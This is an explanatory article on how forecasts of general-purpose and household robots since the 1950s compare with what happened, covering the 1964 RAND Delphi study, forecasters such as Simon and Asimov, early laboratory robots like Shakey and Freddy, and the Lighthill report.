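# Forecasts of general-purpose and household robots since 1950, and what happened

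## What counts as a general-purpose robot and how a forecast is scored

A general-purpose robot can do many different physical tasks in places nobody has arranged for it, without engineers rebuilding it for each task. The household robot, which would cook, clean and do the laundry in a private home, is the version most people have in mind. Since the 1950s, engineers, professional forecasters and AI researchers have predicted when such machines, and factories that run without workers, would arrive. Most of the dates so far have passed without the predicted machine appearing. Judging whether a particular forecast failed still takes care, because "robot" can mean anything from a welding arm to a vacuum cleaner, and a machine can exist in a laboratory for decades before anyone can buy it.

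### From sensing to movement

*Robotics* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. An actuator turns energy into motion and is usually an electric motor. Autonomy here means that the machine does its intended task based on its current state and what it senses, without a person stepping in. An arm that somebody steers from another room (teleoperation) therefore doesn't meet the definition, and ISO classes it under "robotic devices". The distinction matters because a steered machine folding shirts can be very hard to tell from an autonomous one on film.

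A robot with an arm has sensors, a controller, motors and some kind of hand. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), a draft revision of the vocabulary, divides sensors into those that measure the robot's own state, such as an encoder that reads the angle of a joint, and those that measure its surroundings, such as cameras and touch or force sensors. The controller is the computer and software that turn these readings into commands. The hand may be a gripper, though many factory arms have a welding gun or spray gun instead.

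To pick up a mug, a robot typically starts with a camera image, from which software estimates where the mug stands and which way the handle points. The controller chooses a position and angle for the gripper, then calculates the joint angles that would put it there, a step called inverse kinematics. It plans a route to those angles and drives the motors. While the arm moves, encoders measure the actual angles many times a second, and the controller corrects any difference. Once the fingers touch the mug, force sensors measure how hard they press, and the controller adjusts the grip. Errors early in this chain carry through to the end. If the shoulder joint is off by one degree, a gripper a metre away lands about 1.7 centimetres from its target, which is enough to knock a mug over.

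### A stored path and an unknown kitchen

A factory arm can skip most of these steps. A worker moves it through the positions the job requires, either by hand or with a handheld control unit, and the controller stores the positions and replays them. ISO calls this teach programming. The Unimate, the first industrial robot, worked by repeating stored motions, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec's encyclopaedia article *robotics* (2003). Such an arm still runs the feedback loop, but the feedback can come from its own joints alone. If no sensor detects the car door, the door has to arrive in the same place every time.

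Ayres (1981) observed that industrial robots were then used only for repetitive, preprogrammable tasks, such as spot welding and loading machine tools, in workplaces where engineers could remove practically all of the variability.

*What the Home of the Future is Missing Today*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, quotes Siddharth Srivastava, who directs a robotics laboratory at Arizona State University, on why homes are harder for robots than roads are. Traffic rules are fairly standard and limit what other drivers will do, but a home has no lanes or traffic lights, every floor plan is different, and the people in it are "wildly unpredictable". In the same article, Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee of Cornell University, who works on robot arms that feed people with severe mobility problems, gives the example of a new dish at dinner. A person can work out how to eat it,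 but an unfamiliar texture, or one food lying on top of another, can be enough to make the robot fail.

ISO describes an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", where "multipurpose" means that a programmer can give the same arm another job. "General-purpose" is a much stronger condition, because the robot must handle new tasks and rooms without a programmer's visit for each one. A general-purpose household robot must do this in a private home, which excludes machines built for one chore, such as robot vacuums. Human shape is neither required nor sufficient. Honda's two-legged Asimo could climb stairs and shake hands, but Moravec judged it incapable of any useful task.

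### Medians, quartiles and the Delphi study

Many robot forecasts are one person's remark in a speech or a magazine. Others come from surveys. The most influential early survey format was the Delphi study, in which experts estimate dates over several rounds and see the group's answers after each one. Gordon and Helmer ran one for the RAND Corporation and described it in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). Its six panels covered subjects from population to weapons, and one dealt with automation. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. The experts did not debate face to face, because the designers didn't want a good speaker or a famous name to sway the rest. Experts who disagreed with the majority could give their reasons, and the next questionnaire included some of them.

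Each expert assigned probabilities to an event happening in different future periods, and Gordon and Helmer used these to calculate the year by which that expert gave the event a 50 percent chance. They then put the experts' years in order. The median is the middle year, and the quartiles mark off the earliest and latest quarters. For "reliable weather forecasts", the first such calculation gave a median of 1975 and quartiles of 1972 and 1988. Half of the panel expected an even chance by 1975, and a quarter didn't expect one until after 1988. Extreme answers distort a median less than an average. On a direct link between brain and computer, the automation panel's median was 2010 while its upper quartile was 2600, and some experts answered "never" on other items.

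Such a median is based on few people. Gordon and Helmer received an average of 14.5 completed questionnaires per panel per round, and 42 of their 82 respondents were RAND staff or consultants. The median is also the year by which an event has an even chance of having happened. If the experts were well calibrated, about half of their events should happen later than that, so one late event is weak evidence of bad forecasting. A long run of late events is stronger evidence, but not as strong as it would be if the forecasts were independent, because experts surveyed in the same year tend to share the same enthusiasms.

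The spread of the experts' answers matters as much as the median. Gordon and Helmer found that the gap between the quartiles was, on average, about as long as the wait until the median year, with roughly a third of the gap before the median and two thirds after it. If the median is *x* years away, the quartiles therefore fall near ⅔*x* and 1⅔*x*. Gordon and Helmer also asked for the year by which experts were 90 percent confident the event would happen, and this was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50 percent year. For a forecast made in 1964 with a median of 1990, 26 years away, the typical quartiles would be about 1981 and 2007, and the typical 90 percent year about 2011.

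Over repeated rounds, the gap between the quartiles of the answers shrank to about five eighths of its original size. The respondents agreed more, but this does not show that their forecasts were more accurate. Some of the added agreement came from better wording. One automation item concerned a machine that could comprehend an IQ test and score above 150. After the organisers added a parenthesis defining "comprehend", the upper quartile moved from 2025 to 2000.

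### Four levels of success

The automation panel also forecast when there would be "widespread use of robot services", giving refuse collection, "household slaves" and sewer inspection as examples. The published list is ordered by median date, and robot services fall between an item dated 1979 and one dated 1990. At least half of the panel therefore chose 1990 or earlier as the year by which such services had a 50% chance of being widespread.

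It is harder to say exactly what they expected by then. A city could have robot refuse trucks but no kitchen robots, and readers might disagree about whether remote-controlled sewer cameras count. The report's summaries add to the confusion by placing "many menial robot services" in the world of 2000 but listing household robots among the probable features of 2100. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that several asked for a specific date for something that would develop gradually.

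Household robots are a plain case of gradual development, and a fair score has to specify the stage. Four levels cover most forecasts:

1. A staged demonstration is a task done once or a few times under conditions the builders chose.
2. Unaided performance is a task done reliably, with no human operator, in a place the robot has not encountered before.
3. A product on sale is a machine that the intended buyers can order and receive, and that does the work in question. Prototypes and deposits on future models do not qualify.
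4. Widespread use is ownership or use by a large share of the households or firms the forecast was about.

The levels usually come in this order, but they don't have to. For example, a company can sell a robot that depends on a remote operator in difficult moments, which reaches the third level without the second. No fixed percentage defines a "large share", so a verdict at the fourth level should include the ownership figure where one exists.

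### Household robots by 1990

Whether a forecast like "household robots by 1990" came true depends on the level used to score it and on whether a machine that does a single chore counts.

| Level | Many chores, by 1990 | Floor cleaning only, by 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Staged demonstration | Partly: laboratories had shown separate skills | Yes |
| Unaided performance | No | No: the machines needed expert installation |
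| Product on sale | No | For firms, at high prices |
| Widespread use | No | No |

The evidence for most of these entries comes from Moravec. By the late 1970s researchers had machines that could see, move, handle objects and reason at the same time, but so poorly that they provoked a wave of criticism. A generous judge could say they demonstrated the component abilities of a general-purpose robot. In the 1980s several small American companies sold robots for transport, floor cleaning and security. These often cost more than $50,000, and no company sold more than a few dozen in a decade. In 2003 Moravec still wrote that the techniques for recognising objects and navigating rooms worked in narrow settings but failed in more general ones.

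If the forecast meant widespread use, as the RAND item specified, it missed in both columns. The first affordable robot vacuums appeared in the early 2000s, so if a single-task machine on sale counts, the forecast was a little over ten years early. *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, reports that close to 20.1 million consumer service robots were sold in 2024, of which 97 percent, or about 19.5 million, were for domestic tasks. These tasks include floor cleaning and lawn mowing, according to the IFR press release *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* (2025), which also notes that the numbers come from a sample of 294 suppliers. Annual sales do not give the share of homes that own a robot, so they don't settle whether any particular country has reached the fourth level. The federation also registered 536 sales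 of robots for care at home in 2024.

If robot vacuums count, the RAND panel was right about the direction but too early. If they don't, its typical 90 percent year of 2011 also passed with no general-purpose household robot in widespread use, which is a much worse result than a missed median. Excluding vacuums seems fairer to a phrase like "household slaves", which suggests a servant rather than an appliance. Bhattacharjee suggests in the ASME article that even a "smart" dishwasher might count as a robot, because it senses, decides and acts physically. Under that definition, almost any forecast of household robots eventually comes true, so scoring it is uninformative.

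### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to estimate how a new case will turn out. If 2 of 20 comparable forecasts came true on time, the starting estimate for the next one is 10 percent, which the forecaster then adjusts up or down using evidence particular to the new case. Nearly all of the disagreement is over which past forecasts are comparable.

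The RAND study shows how a score depends on which forecasts are counted. Its experts gave a global satellite communication system a median date of 1968, and one was working by the end of the decade. They gave controlled thermonuclear power a median of 1986, and no fusion plant supplies a grid today. Scoring the whole study gives a mixed record, while scoring only the robot item gives a miss. At least one item about information also ran late. The automation panel expected automatic translators with correct grammar by 1979 at the latest, and those took until the 2010s. People also remember and reprint embarrassing predictions more than cautious ones, so a set of famous quotations will look worse than the forecasts people actually made.

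The same choice arises for current forecasts about AI. Some concern only what a system can do on a computer, such as writing software, proving theorems or analysing data. Others depend, often implicitly, on machines also being able to act physically, for instance by running laboratory experiments, building factories or doing every job that people now do. Seventy years of robot forecasts may be the right reference class for this second group, in which case its dates should be moved much later. Or the record may be a poor guide, because today's robots, unlike earlier ones, learn from data. The answer depends on why the earlier forecasts missed their dates and whether the same causes still apply.

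## Forecasts of robot servants, 1950 to 1973

RAND's forecast of robot servants is the best documented from these years because Gordon and Helmer published their questionnaires along with the results. Readers can see how household robots got into the study, how few people put a date on them, and what else the same people expected. If the automation panel expected robots far too early, it matters whether its forecasts about computers were just as wrong.

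### The automation panel

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 responded. The largest groups were engineers (20), physical scientists (17), mathematicians and logicians (14), and economists (12). Five respondents were writers. The participants who let RAND print their names included the science-fiction authors Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor, who invented holography, and the mathematician Richard Hamming. The printed list doesn't show which panel each person was on, so it is unclear whether Asimov or Clarke gave a date for the robot item.

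The automation panel was small and its membership kept changing. Its members returned 10 questionnaires in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth. The participation percentages imply that about 26 people took part, of whom 4 answered all four rounds and 11 answered only one. Some were volunteers from other panels. RAND sent every respondent the questionnaires for all six subjects, with the one for their own panel on a special colour of paper, and respondents could also fill in the others. Gordon and Helmer conceded that this somewhat diluted the answers of the most competent experts. One respondent complained of "a multitude of incompetent guessers".

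The panel also reached less agreement than the science, space and weapons panels. Over repeated rounds, the gap between its upper and lower quartiles shrank to 73 percent of its original size, compared with 60 to 63 percent for those panels.

### How household robots entered the study

The experts on the panel, not RAND, suggested household robots. In the first round Gordon and Helmer asked the experts to propose developments, and in the second sent them a list of nearly forty proposals. One was "robot services", which already had the three examples that appear in the published item. The list also included pocket-size computers, a phonetic typewriter and a permanent telephone number for each person, but none of these were among the 25 items RAND published.

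Gordon and Helmer told the experts to count a gradual development as implemented once its effect on society was no longer negligible. This condition is easier to meet than "widespread use", the phrase in the published item. Since the wording changed between rounds, the experts may not all have had the same threshold in mind. The difference hardly matters for household robots, which had met neither condition by 1990.

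By the fourth round, the organisers considered the robot item settled enough to announce a majority opinion. They asked the panel for new dates on five other items, including the machine that would pass IQ tests. A weakness of the procedure was that mainly dissenters gave reasons, so an item on which most experts agreed early needed little defence. The published material contains no argument that robot servants would be feasible by the panel's date. Gordon and Helmer concluded that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions and given the panel more chance to criticise them.

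The space panel considered intelligent robots that could make decisions while exploring hostile environments. Its members agreed almost unanimously that such robots would come, but their dates were so far apart that the organisers dropped the item. Gordon and Helmer inferred that the development would be gradual, and that experts could date it only if the question were much more specific. The automation panel's robot item was also too vague, perhaps more so.

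### What the forecasters thought would follow

Nobody at RAND seems to have thought household robots an eccentric idea. Gordon and Helmer's list of the forecasts that surprised them included the very widespread use of drugs to control personality and the panel's failure to reject gravity control outright, but not robot servants. Their sketch of the world in 1984 had automation performing "many service operations", and in their commentary they expected robots to take over many services, especially the more menial ones, and leave large parts of the population without suitable work.

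Almost all members of the automation panel also called unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheavals. The panel rated ten possible countermeasures for effectiveness, desirability and the probability that governments would adopt them. Retraining and new types of employment ranked near the top. A law to protect household and service jobs from automation came last, rated between nil and minor for effectiveness on average and negatively for desirability. Still, proposing such a law would have made little sense unless machines might soon compete with domestic workers.

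Even so, these experts expected office work and management decisions to be automated before manual work such as housework. Their median date for automating enough office work and services to displace a quarter of the work force fell between 1974 and 1979, and their median for widespread automatic decision-making by management was 1979. They expected robots that could do housework later than both, at about the same time as automated interpretation of medical symptoms and at most about a decade before a machine with a very high IQ.

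### The reasons for optimism

The questionnaires give some idea of the thinking behind these dates. In their opening questions, which the science panel read before proposing anything, Gordon and Helmer wrote that scientific and technological innovation was speeding up and the time between an invention and its use was getting shorter. They believed that many generations of inventions could find applications within the fifty years of the study.

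In the exchange about the IQ machine, a minority of the automation panel argued for an earlier date than the majority did, because they thought researchers would by then have solved problems such as generalised pattern recognition. Pattern recognition means identifying something despite variation in how it looks or sounds, such as a mug seen from an unfamiliar angle or a word spoken in an unfamiliar accent. A household robot needs it at least as much as a machine taking a test does. If a panel member wrongly assumed that this problem would be solved in the 1970s, that mistake would have led to early dates for translation, IQ tests and robot servants.

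One respondent wrote that scientists now hesitated to call anything impossible and seemed to feel that they could solve any precisely formulated problem. But nobody had formulated "tidy the kitchen" precisely. A human servant can follow that instruction only because they already know what a tidy kitchen looks like, which objects break and which leftovers to keep.

### Information, thinking and physical machines

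The published list includes three kinds of forecast. Some, such as a direct link between shops and banks, needed computers only to store, find and transmit records. Translation and IQ tests needed machines to do something closer to thinking. Robot services and automated highways needed machines to act physically. All the forecasts come from the same study, so differences in their accuracy can't be due to some having been made in a more optimistic decade.

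Exact medians are available for only some of the items. For the rest, as for robot services, the neighbouring items on each list give a range. Automated legal look-up, for example, falls between items dated 1974 and 1979. The central data store comes from the science panel's list, and the other items in the table come from the automation panel's.

| Group | Item | Median forecast | When it arrived | Years late |
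|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Direct link from shops to banks | 1974–1979 | First networks in 1973, common in the 1980s | 0 to about 10 |
| Information | Automated legal look-up | 1974–1979 | 1973 | 0 |
| Information | Central data store with wide access | 1975–1983 | 1972 for specialists, 1990s for the public | 0 to about 20 |
| Thinking | Translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | About 2016 | 37 to 42 |
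| Thinking | Score above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | About 2025, open to dispute | About 35 |
| Physical | Robot services, household part | 1979–1990 | Not yet in 2026 | At least 36 to 47 |
| Physical | Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | Driverless taxis in 2020, no automated highways | 10 to 30 for autopilots |

The arrival dates involve some judgement. For the information forecasts, the first working services appeared at about the forecast time or earlier. Lexis, a database that lets lawyers search the text of court decisions, went on sale in 1973. In the same year, the bank-card company that later became Visa began authorising purchases electronically, although most shops did not have terminals until the following decade. Specialists could search commercial databases by telephone line from the early 1970s, while ordinary households had to wait for the World Wide Web. The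 central data store was therefore on time or up to two decades late, depending on how many people needed access for it to count as "wide access".

The date for machine translation depends on the quality required. The second-round list apparently had separate entries for translators with crude grammar and with correct grammar, and the published item specifies correct grammar. The rough machine translation already in use in the 1970s would meet only the crude-grammar standard. The table uses 2016, when Google began moving its translation service to neural networks, which made fluent output common for major languages. Someone stricter about errors could choose a later year.

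The IQ item is even harder to judge. Gordon and Helmer's final wording required only that the machine respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. Large AI models could take such tests by the mid-2020s, but published tests may have been in their training data, and test makers calibrated the scores on people. The date of 2025 is therefore a reasonable guess. In any case, the panel was far too early, since roughly three quarters of the experts gave dates of 2000 or earlier.

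For car autopilots, the table uses 2020, when Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area. A panellist who had in mind roads that steered every car would say the forecast had not come true, since no country has built a network of automated highways. The household part of the robot item has arrived only as demonstrations or limited early products.

An error of 35 years is worse in a forecast made ten years ahead than in one made fifty years ahead, so dividing the actual wait since 1964 by the wait the panel expected gives a fairer comparison than lateness in years. The IQ machine took about 61 years instead of 26, or 2.3 times as long. Translation took about 52 years instead of 10 to 15, or 3.5 to 5.2 times as long. Robot services have so far taken 62 years instead of 15 to 26, which is at least 2.4 and possibly more than 4 times as long, and the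 ratio is still growing. Car autopilots did better than any of these, taking 1.2 to 2.2 times as long as expected.

The forecasts about physical tasks and those about thinking both ran decades late, while the forecasts about information came true roughly on schedule. On this evidence, the physical forecasts did not do clearly worse than the thinking ones. An observer in 2010 would have found no fluent machine translation, no machine with a high IQ and no robot servant, and would have had little reason to single out robots as a failure. Machines that can translate fluently and take general tests have since arrived, but general-purpose household robots have not.

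The scoring standard could still change this result. Under a lenient standard that counts crude translation and robot vacuums, the panel's translation forecast was roughly on time and its household robot forecast was 12 to 23 years late. Under a strict standard, the two forecasts did about equally badly until the 2010s. It would be misleading to apply a lenient standard to one and a strict standard to the other. The comparison also can't support a precise estimate of how much extra time physical action adds, because the thinking and physical groups have only two items each, with large errors that probably share a cause.

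Other items on the lists suggest that physical machinery itself was not the obstacle. The automation panel's median forecast for automated rapid transit fell between 1974 and 1979. London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves between stations under an operator's supervision, and the French city of Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983. The space panel's median forecast for a crewed Moon landing fell between 1968 and 1970, and the landing came in 1969. A metro train runs on a fixed track closed to other traffic. The Moon landing was an enormous undertaking, but its planners could specify the task years ahead and spend freely on a few flights. A robot servant has to deal with whatever it finds in each new home, at a price a household can pay.

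Thinking tasks could also be demonstrated without coming into ordinary use. The median forecast for automated interpretation of medical symptoms fell between 1979 and 1990. In the 1970s researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections and did as well as specialists in a test on selected cases, but doctors did not adopt it for routine care. The forecast was on time for a demonstration but much too early for ordinary medical practice.

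### RAND's own assessment

RAND revisited the study more than half a century later. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) reported that many of the predictions had come true, including artificial organs, oral contraception and automated translators. She also noted that robotics had eliminated some jobs, but she did not assess the predictions about household robots.

She counts a forecast as correct if the technology exists now, regardless of when it was due. Translators count as a success by that standard even though they took more than three times as long as the panel expected. Any forecast of a possible technology becomes more likely to pass as time goes on. The date matters a great deal for planning, since a household or government that prepared for robot servants to arrive in 1985 would have done so at least 15 years too early.

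Bauman's look-back also understates the support for one of the stranger forecasts, attributing to a single expert the idea of breeding intelligent apes and cetaceans for "low-grade labor". In the original, the science panel's median date for this was 2020, meaning that half of the experts who answered gave it at least an even chance of happening by then, though the upper quartile was "never". The automation panel expected robots to be doing menial work at least thirty years before the science panel's date for specially bred apes.

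### Helmer's forecasts for 2000

Three years after the RAND report, Helmer focused less on robots. In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, a paper for a conference in Tokyo, Helmer (1967) sorted his forecasts for the year 2000 into three grades of confidence and did not mention household robots in any of them.

He considered it virtually certain that people would live in urban complexes "surrounded by numerous automata". His examples all handled information: automated libraries and data banks, credit cards in place of almost all cash, teaching machines, portable video telephones and automatic translation. He rated highly intelligent machines that collaborated with scientists and engineers as very probable, his middle grade, and fully automated highways as less probable but with a good chance. His confidence in these forecasts fell from machines that handle information to machines that think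 to machines that move through the world, and they have arrived in roughly that order.

The grades were too high overall, because Helmer was overconfident about space travel and machine thinking. He was virtually certain of a permanent colony on the Moon by 2000 and considered a human landing on Mars almost certain by then, but neither has happened. Fluent machine translation and machines that scientists could reasonably call collaborators both came well after 2000. Helmer avoided another miss by leaving out household robots.

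Helmer based much of his optimism on two trends. He expected the world's scientific manpower to grow at least fivefold by 2000 and each researcher's productivity to double, for a tenfold increase in scientific output. He also pointed out that in about twenty years the components of electronic computers had become 100 times smaller, 100,000 times cheaper and 100,000 times faster. He used these figures to argue for progress in social planning rather than robotics. Forecasters of the time could measure the rapid improvement in computer hardware, but nobody had a comparable measure of how well a machine could find a cup behind a cereal packet or pick up a wet plate, and a trend in processor speed is little help in judging how far those abilities have to go.

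Helmer had also become dissatisfied with asking about each development separately. He argued that one development can make another more likely by removing a technical obstacle or creating demand, and that future surveys should take these connections into account. The 1964 robot item would have suited this approach, because robot servants depended on several other developments. An expert would have had to estimate when reliable object recognition, a cheap and dexterous hand, and software that could cope with an unfamiliar room would arrive. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of arriving by 1990, the chance of having all three would be 12.5 percent. The real chances would not be independent, since progress in one area often helps another, but the combined chance can never be higher than that of the least likely part.

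### Simon, Cronkite and Asimov

Herbert Simon was an economist and political scientist who had co-written some of the first AI programs, including one that proved theorems in logic. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), and again in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That meant by 1980 or 1985, depending on the book.

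Simon forecast what machines would be able to do, which is a weaker claim than saying that everybody would own one. A single reliable robot in a laboratory could have counted in his favour, whatever its price. But "any work" includes cleaning a house, nursing a patient and repairing a roof, and no machine could do these jobs unaided in 1985, so the forecast failed regardless of price or demand. Early success with theorem proving may have encouraged it, although a program that manipulates logical symbols, unlike a roofer, receives its problem in a clean and complete form.

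Television brought the idea of robot servants to a much larger audience. In March 1967 Walter Cronkite, the presenter of the *CBS Evening News*, showed a future home in "At Home, 2001", an episode of the series *The 21st Century*. He said that robots were coming to help around the house, and that in 2001 they might cook and serve breakfast. Because he said "might", this is hard to score as a prediction. If it counts as one, it was wrong, because a family in 2001 could not buy a robot that made breakfast. Kitchen machines were still separate appliances that a person had to load and empty.

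Asimov was more careful about robots. In August 1964, a month before RAND published the study he had taken part in, *The New York Times* printed his *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014*. He wrote that robots would exist in 2014 but would be neither common nor very good. He imagined that IBM might exhibit a robot housemaid at the fair that was large, clumsy and slow but could do general tidying and cleaning and operate appliances.

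Asimov's forecast described the state of the art fifty years later well. By 2014 laboratories had two-armed robots on wheels that could fold laundry or fetch a drink, usually very slowly and under favourable conditions, and hardly any household owned a robot that could do more than clean floors. His forecast stands out because he specified how good the robots would be and how many people would have them. He presented his robot housemaid as a staged demonstration at a fair, and didn't assume that a machine fit for an exhibit would soon be fit for sale. He also allowed fifty years, about twice as long as the latest median that the automation panel could have given for robot services.

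Asimov was much less cautious elsewhere in the same article. He expected that by 2014 machines would be able to do nearly all routine jobs better than people, and that humanity would largely have become a race of machine tenders. In 2014 people still cleaned hotel rooms, picked fruit and stocked shelves by hand. His accurate sentence on household robots shows that a forecaster could know in 1964 that a clumsy prototype was more likely than a good servant, but it does not show that he had a generally reliable method.

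By the early 1970s AI researchers were forecasting the future of their own field. *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) brought the Delphi approach to the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Two of its four authors, Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum, worked at the Stanford Research Institute, where engineers had already built Shakey, a mobile robot that used a camera and planned its own movements. Forecasters could now watch a robot try to act in a room instead of having to imagine it.

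## The first laboratory robots and Moravec's paradox, 1966 to 1999

Engineers at the Stanford Research Institute started work on Shakey in 1966. It was a tall wheeled cabinet with a television camera, a range finder and bump sensors, and a radio link connected it to a computer in another room. Shakey had no arm and could move things only by pushing them. But it was the first mobile robot whose software could work out the steps to reach a goal that a person typed in, such as moving a certain block to a certain room.

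### Planning in a room of blocks

Shakey's software repeated a cycle of seeing, updating a model of the rooms, planning and moving. Vision programs of the time searched the camera image for straight boundaries and used geometry to join them into outlines of probable objects. Moravec called this approach tedious to program, and it often failed when an unplanned detail in the image caused errors in the first steps. The program added the objects it found to the model, a list of logical statements such as "the robot is in room 1", "box A is in room 2" and "door D joins rooms 1 and 2".

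A planning program called STRIPS used this list. For each action, it stored the action's preconditions, the statements the action would make false, and the statements it would make true. For example, to push box A through door D, the robot must be beside the box and the box must be in front of the door. The push removes "box A is in room 2" from the list and adds "box A is in room 1". STRIPS planned backwards. If the goal was to have box A in room 1, it searched for an action that would make this true, found the push, and treated the push's preconditions as new goals. It repeated this until every remaining precondition was already on the list, then sent the actions to the programs that drove the wheels. The robot also had to use its camera to correct its estimated position, because wheels slip.

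STRIPS treated each action as changing only the facts that a programmer had listed for it. That was nearly always accurate in Shakey's few connected rooms, which held large plain blocks and wedges. In a kitchen, pulling a tablecloth also moves the plates and may spill the milk, and the programmer would have to list all these effects in advance. The robot's stored description of the kitchen would also go out of date whenever someone else put something down.

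### Toys, chairs and resistors

Donald Michie's department at the University of Edinburgh built Freddy, a robot with an arm and cameras over a table. In 1973 its second version could assemble a toy car from wooden parts tipped onto the table in a heap. The software picked out features in the camera image, such as holes and sections of outline, and compared these features and the connections between them with stored descriptions of each part. Once the parts were laid out, the arm put them together largely by feel. The engineers simplified the mechanics by moving the table instead of the arm.

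Freddy's builders reported that they could teach it a new product by spending an hour or two showing it the parts and a day or two programming the assembly. This made it far more versatile than a factory arm of the time, which could not have found a part in a heap. But every new product required a programmer, and Freddy could handle only parts it had on file, placed on its own table.

The Stanford Cart, a small wheeled platform, operated in a less tidy scene. Hans Moravec, then a doctoral student of the AI pioneer John McCarthy at Stanford University, programmed it to cross a room full of chairs using one television camera. At each stop the camera slid along a rail and took nine pictures from slightly different positions. Nearby objects shift more between such pictures than distant ones, so the program could calculate how far away each feature was and plan a path. The Cart then rolled forward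 about a metre and stopped to take more pictures. Each metre took 10 to 15 minutes, and in 1979 the Cart crossed 20 metres in about five hours. The method did not require a marked floor or simplified chairs, but everything had to stay still. The Cart did worse outdoors, partly because the shadows moved while the computer was processing the pictures, and on one run it hit an obstacle.

The AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) chose electronics as its next problem. Minsky and Papert (1973), in *Proposal to ARPA for Continuation of Micro-Automation Development*, asked the US Defense Department's research agency to fund a robot that would choose resistors and diodes from a table, insert them in a circuit board and later replace faulty ones. They preferred manufacturing to mining, farming or housing because the objects a robot sees in a factory are relatively simple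 and constrained. They also expected to reuse much of their software for handling toy blocks. A hand with two flat jaws can grip a block by its parallel faces, and most electronic components would require only small changes to the jaws.

They also hoped that, on "another order of sophistication", a command to replace a resistor would generalise to repairing a leaking pipe, or to removing an engine, grinding its valves and putting it back. They gave no date for this and did not explain how it would happen. Unlike a resistor in a known place on a flat board, a leaking pipe may be in the dark behind cleaning bottles, with a corroded joint that no drawing records.

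The arm was not the main difficulty. The one Victor Scheinman designed for the MIT project was meant to lift about 1.4 kilograms, reach a position to within a quarter of a millimetre and complete almost any movement in under a second, for about $3,000 a copy. Research on general-purpose robots also helped to produce a better arm for prepared workplaces. Moravec recounts that Scheinman later worked with Unimation on an arm called PUMA, which assembled dashboard panels and lights from 1978.

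In the late 1990s, researchers were still simplifying their robots' surroundings. The first RoboCup, a robot football tournament, was held in Nagoya in 1997. The pitch was uniformly green, the ball was bright orange, and in the small-robot competition each player had its own pattern of large dots for an overhead camera to track. Even so, finding the ball and pushing it was a major accomplishment.

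### Lighthill's report

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving a growing number of applications for AI grants, and its chairman asked for an outsider's opinion from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow. Lighthill described his report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), as a highly personal view formed in two months of reading and discussion.

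Lighthill saw some respectable progress in automating particular tasks and in modelling the nervous system by computer. He was much more critical of "Building Robots", the work meant to connect the two. By a robot he meant a device that mimics human abilities without trying to replace people in useful work, so his criticism didn't cover the Unimate. He reported that distinguishing everyday objects of markedly different shapes took a discouraging amount of computer time, even against a fairly plain background. He found it "repellingly formidable" to coordinate a mechanical eye and hand even as well as an octopus can learn to do. Some researchers had responded by doing without a machine and giving their programs a written description of blocks on an imaginary table, so that the programs didn't need to see or touch anything.

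Lighthill singled out one general cause of failure, the combinatorial explosion. A robot with ten possible actions at each step has 10 billion possible ten-step plans. A computer that checked a million plans a second, far more than any machine of 1972 could have managed, would take nearly three hours to check them all. For fifteen-step plans it would need more than 30 years, and a computer ten times as fast could add only one step in the same time. Programs avoided the explosion by using rules of thumb and stored facts to ignore most of the possibilities. Lighthill observed that these programs worked only when their programmers had supplied a great deal of knowledge about the particular problem. This was an obstacle to building a general-purpose robot, because its builders couldn't know in advance what problems it would face.

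Scientists whom Lighthill considered able and respected were still telling him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a human, and that machine intelligence might exceed the human level by 2000. He thought it wise to compare earlier predictions with what had happened before believing new ones, in effect using a reference class. He expected general robot building to keep disappointing people over the next 25 years, while robots for practical tasks such as assembly became part of ordinary automation.

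He was right about robots. No general-purpose robot existed in 1997, and the PUMA arm exemplified the practical branch he expected. But he was too pessimistic about recognition. He wrote that the machine reading of handwriting appeared completely out of reach, and that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wholly wasted. By the 1990s the US Post Office was sorting mail with handwriting recognisers, as Moravec noted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Sphinx II, a program Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, could recognise several thousand words from arbitrary English speakers. Past disappointments were therefore a better guide to the future of robots than to that of speech and handwriting recognition, where they proved misleading, although all three looked equally unpromising in 1972.

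### "The general-purpose robot is a mirage"

Lighthill defended his view in a debate with Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London. The SIGART Newsletter (1973) dated the recording to 4 July, and the BBC (1973) listed the broadcast for 30 August with the argument that "The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage".

The programme used Freddy and Shakey to show what robots could then do. Michie, whose department's work was under attack, defended research on versatile robots. The Research Council published written comments by him and other scientists with the report. Freddy was good evidence for part of his case, since one set of equipment could learn to assemble different products in a few days. But the debate was about whether a robot could ever do without reprogramming, and Freddy showed only that reprogramming could be made easier. It didn't refute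 Lighthill's main point, because people still had to supply the knowledge of each product.

McCarthy objected that Lighthill had left out the purpose of AI. In his notes for the programme, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), he defined the field as the study of intellectual mechanisms, such as searching among possible actions or representing a scene, apart from their uses and from how brains carry them out. In his view, stacking blocks and playing chess were experiments on these mechanisms and should not be judged as failed products. He planned to ask whether Lighthill would advise geneticists to study elephants. He also thought 25 years was too short a time to declare failure.

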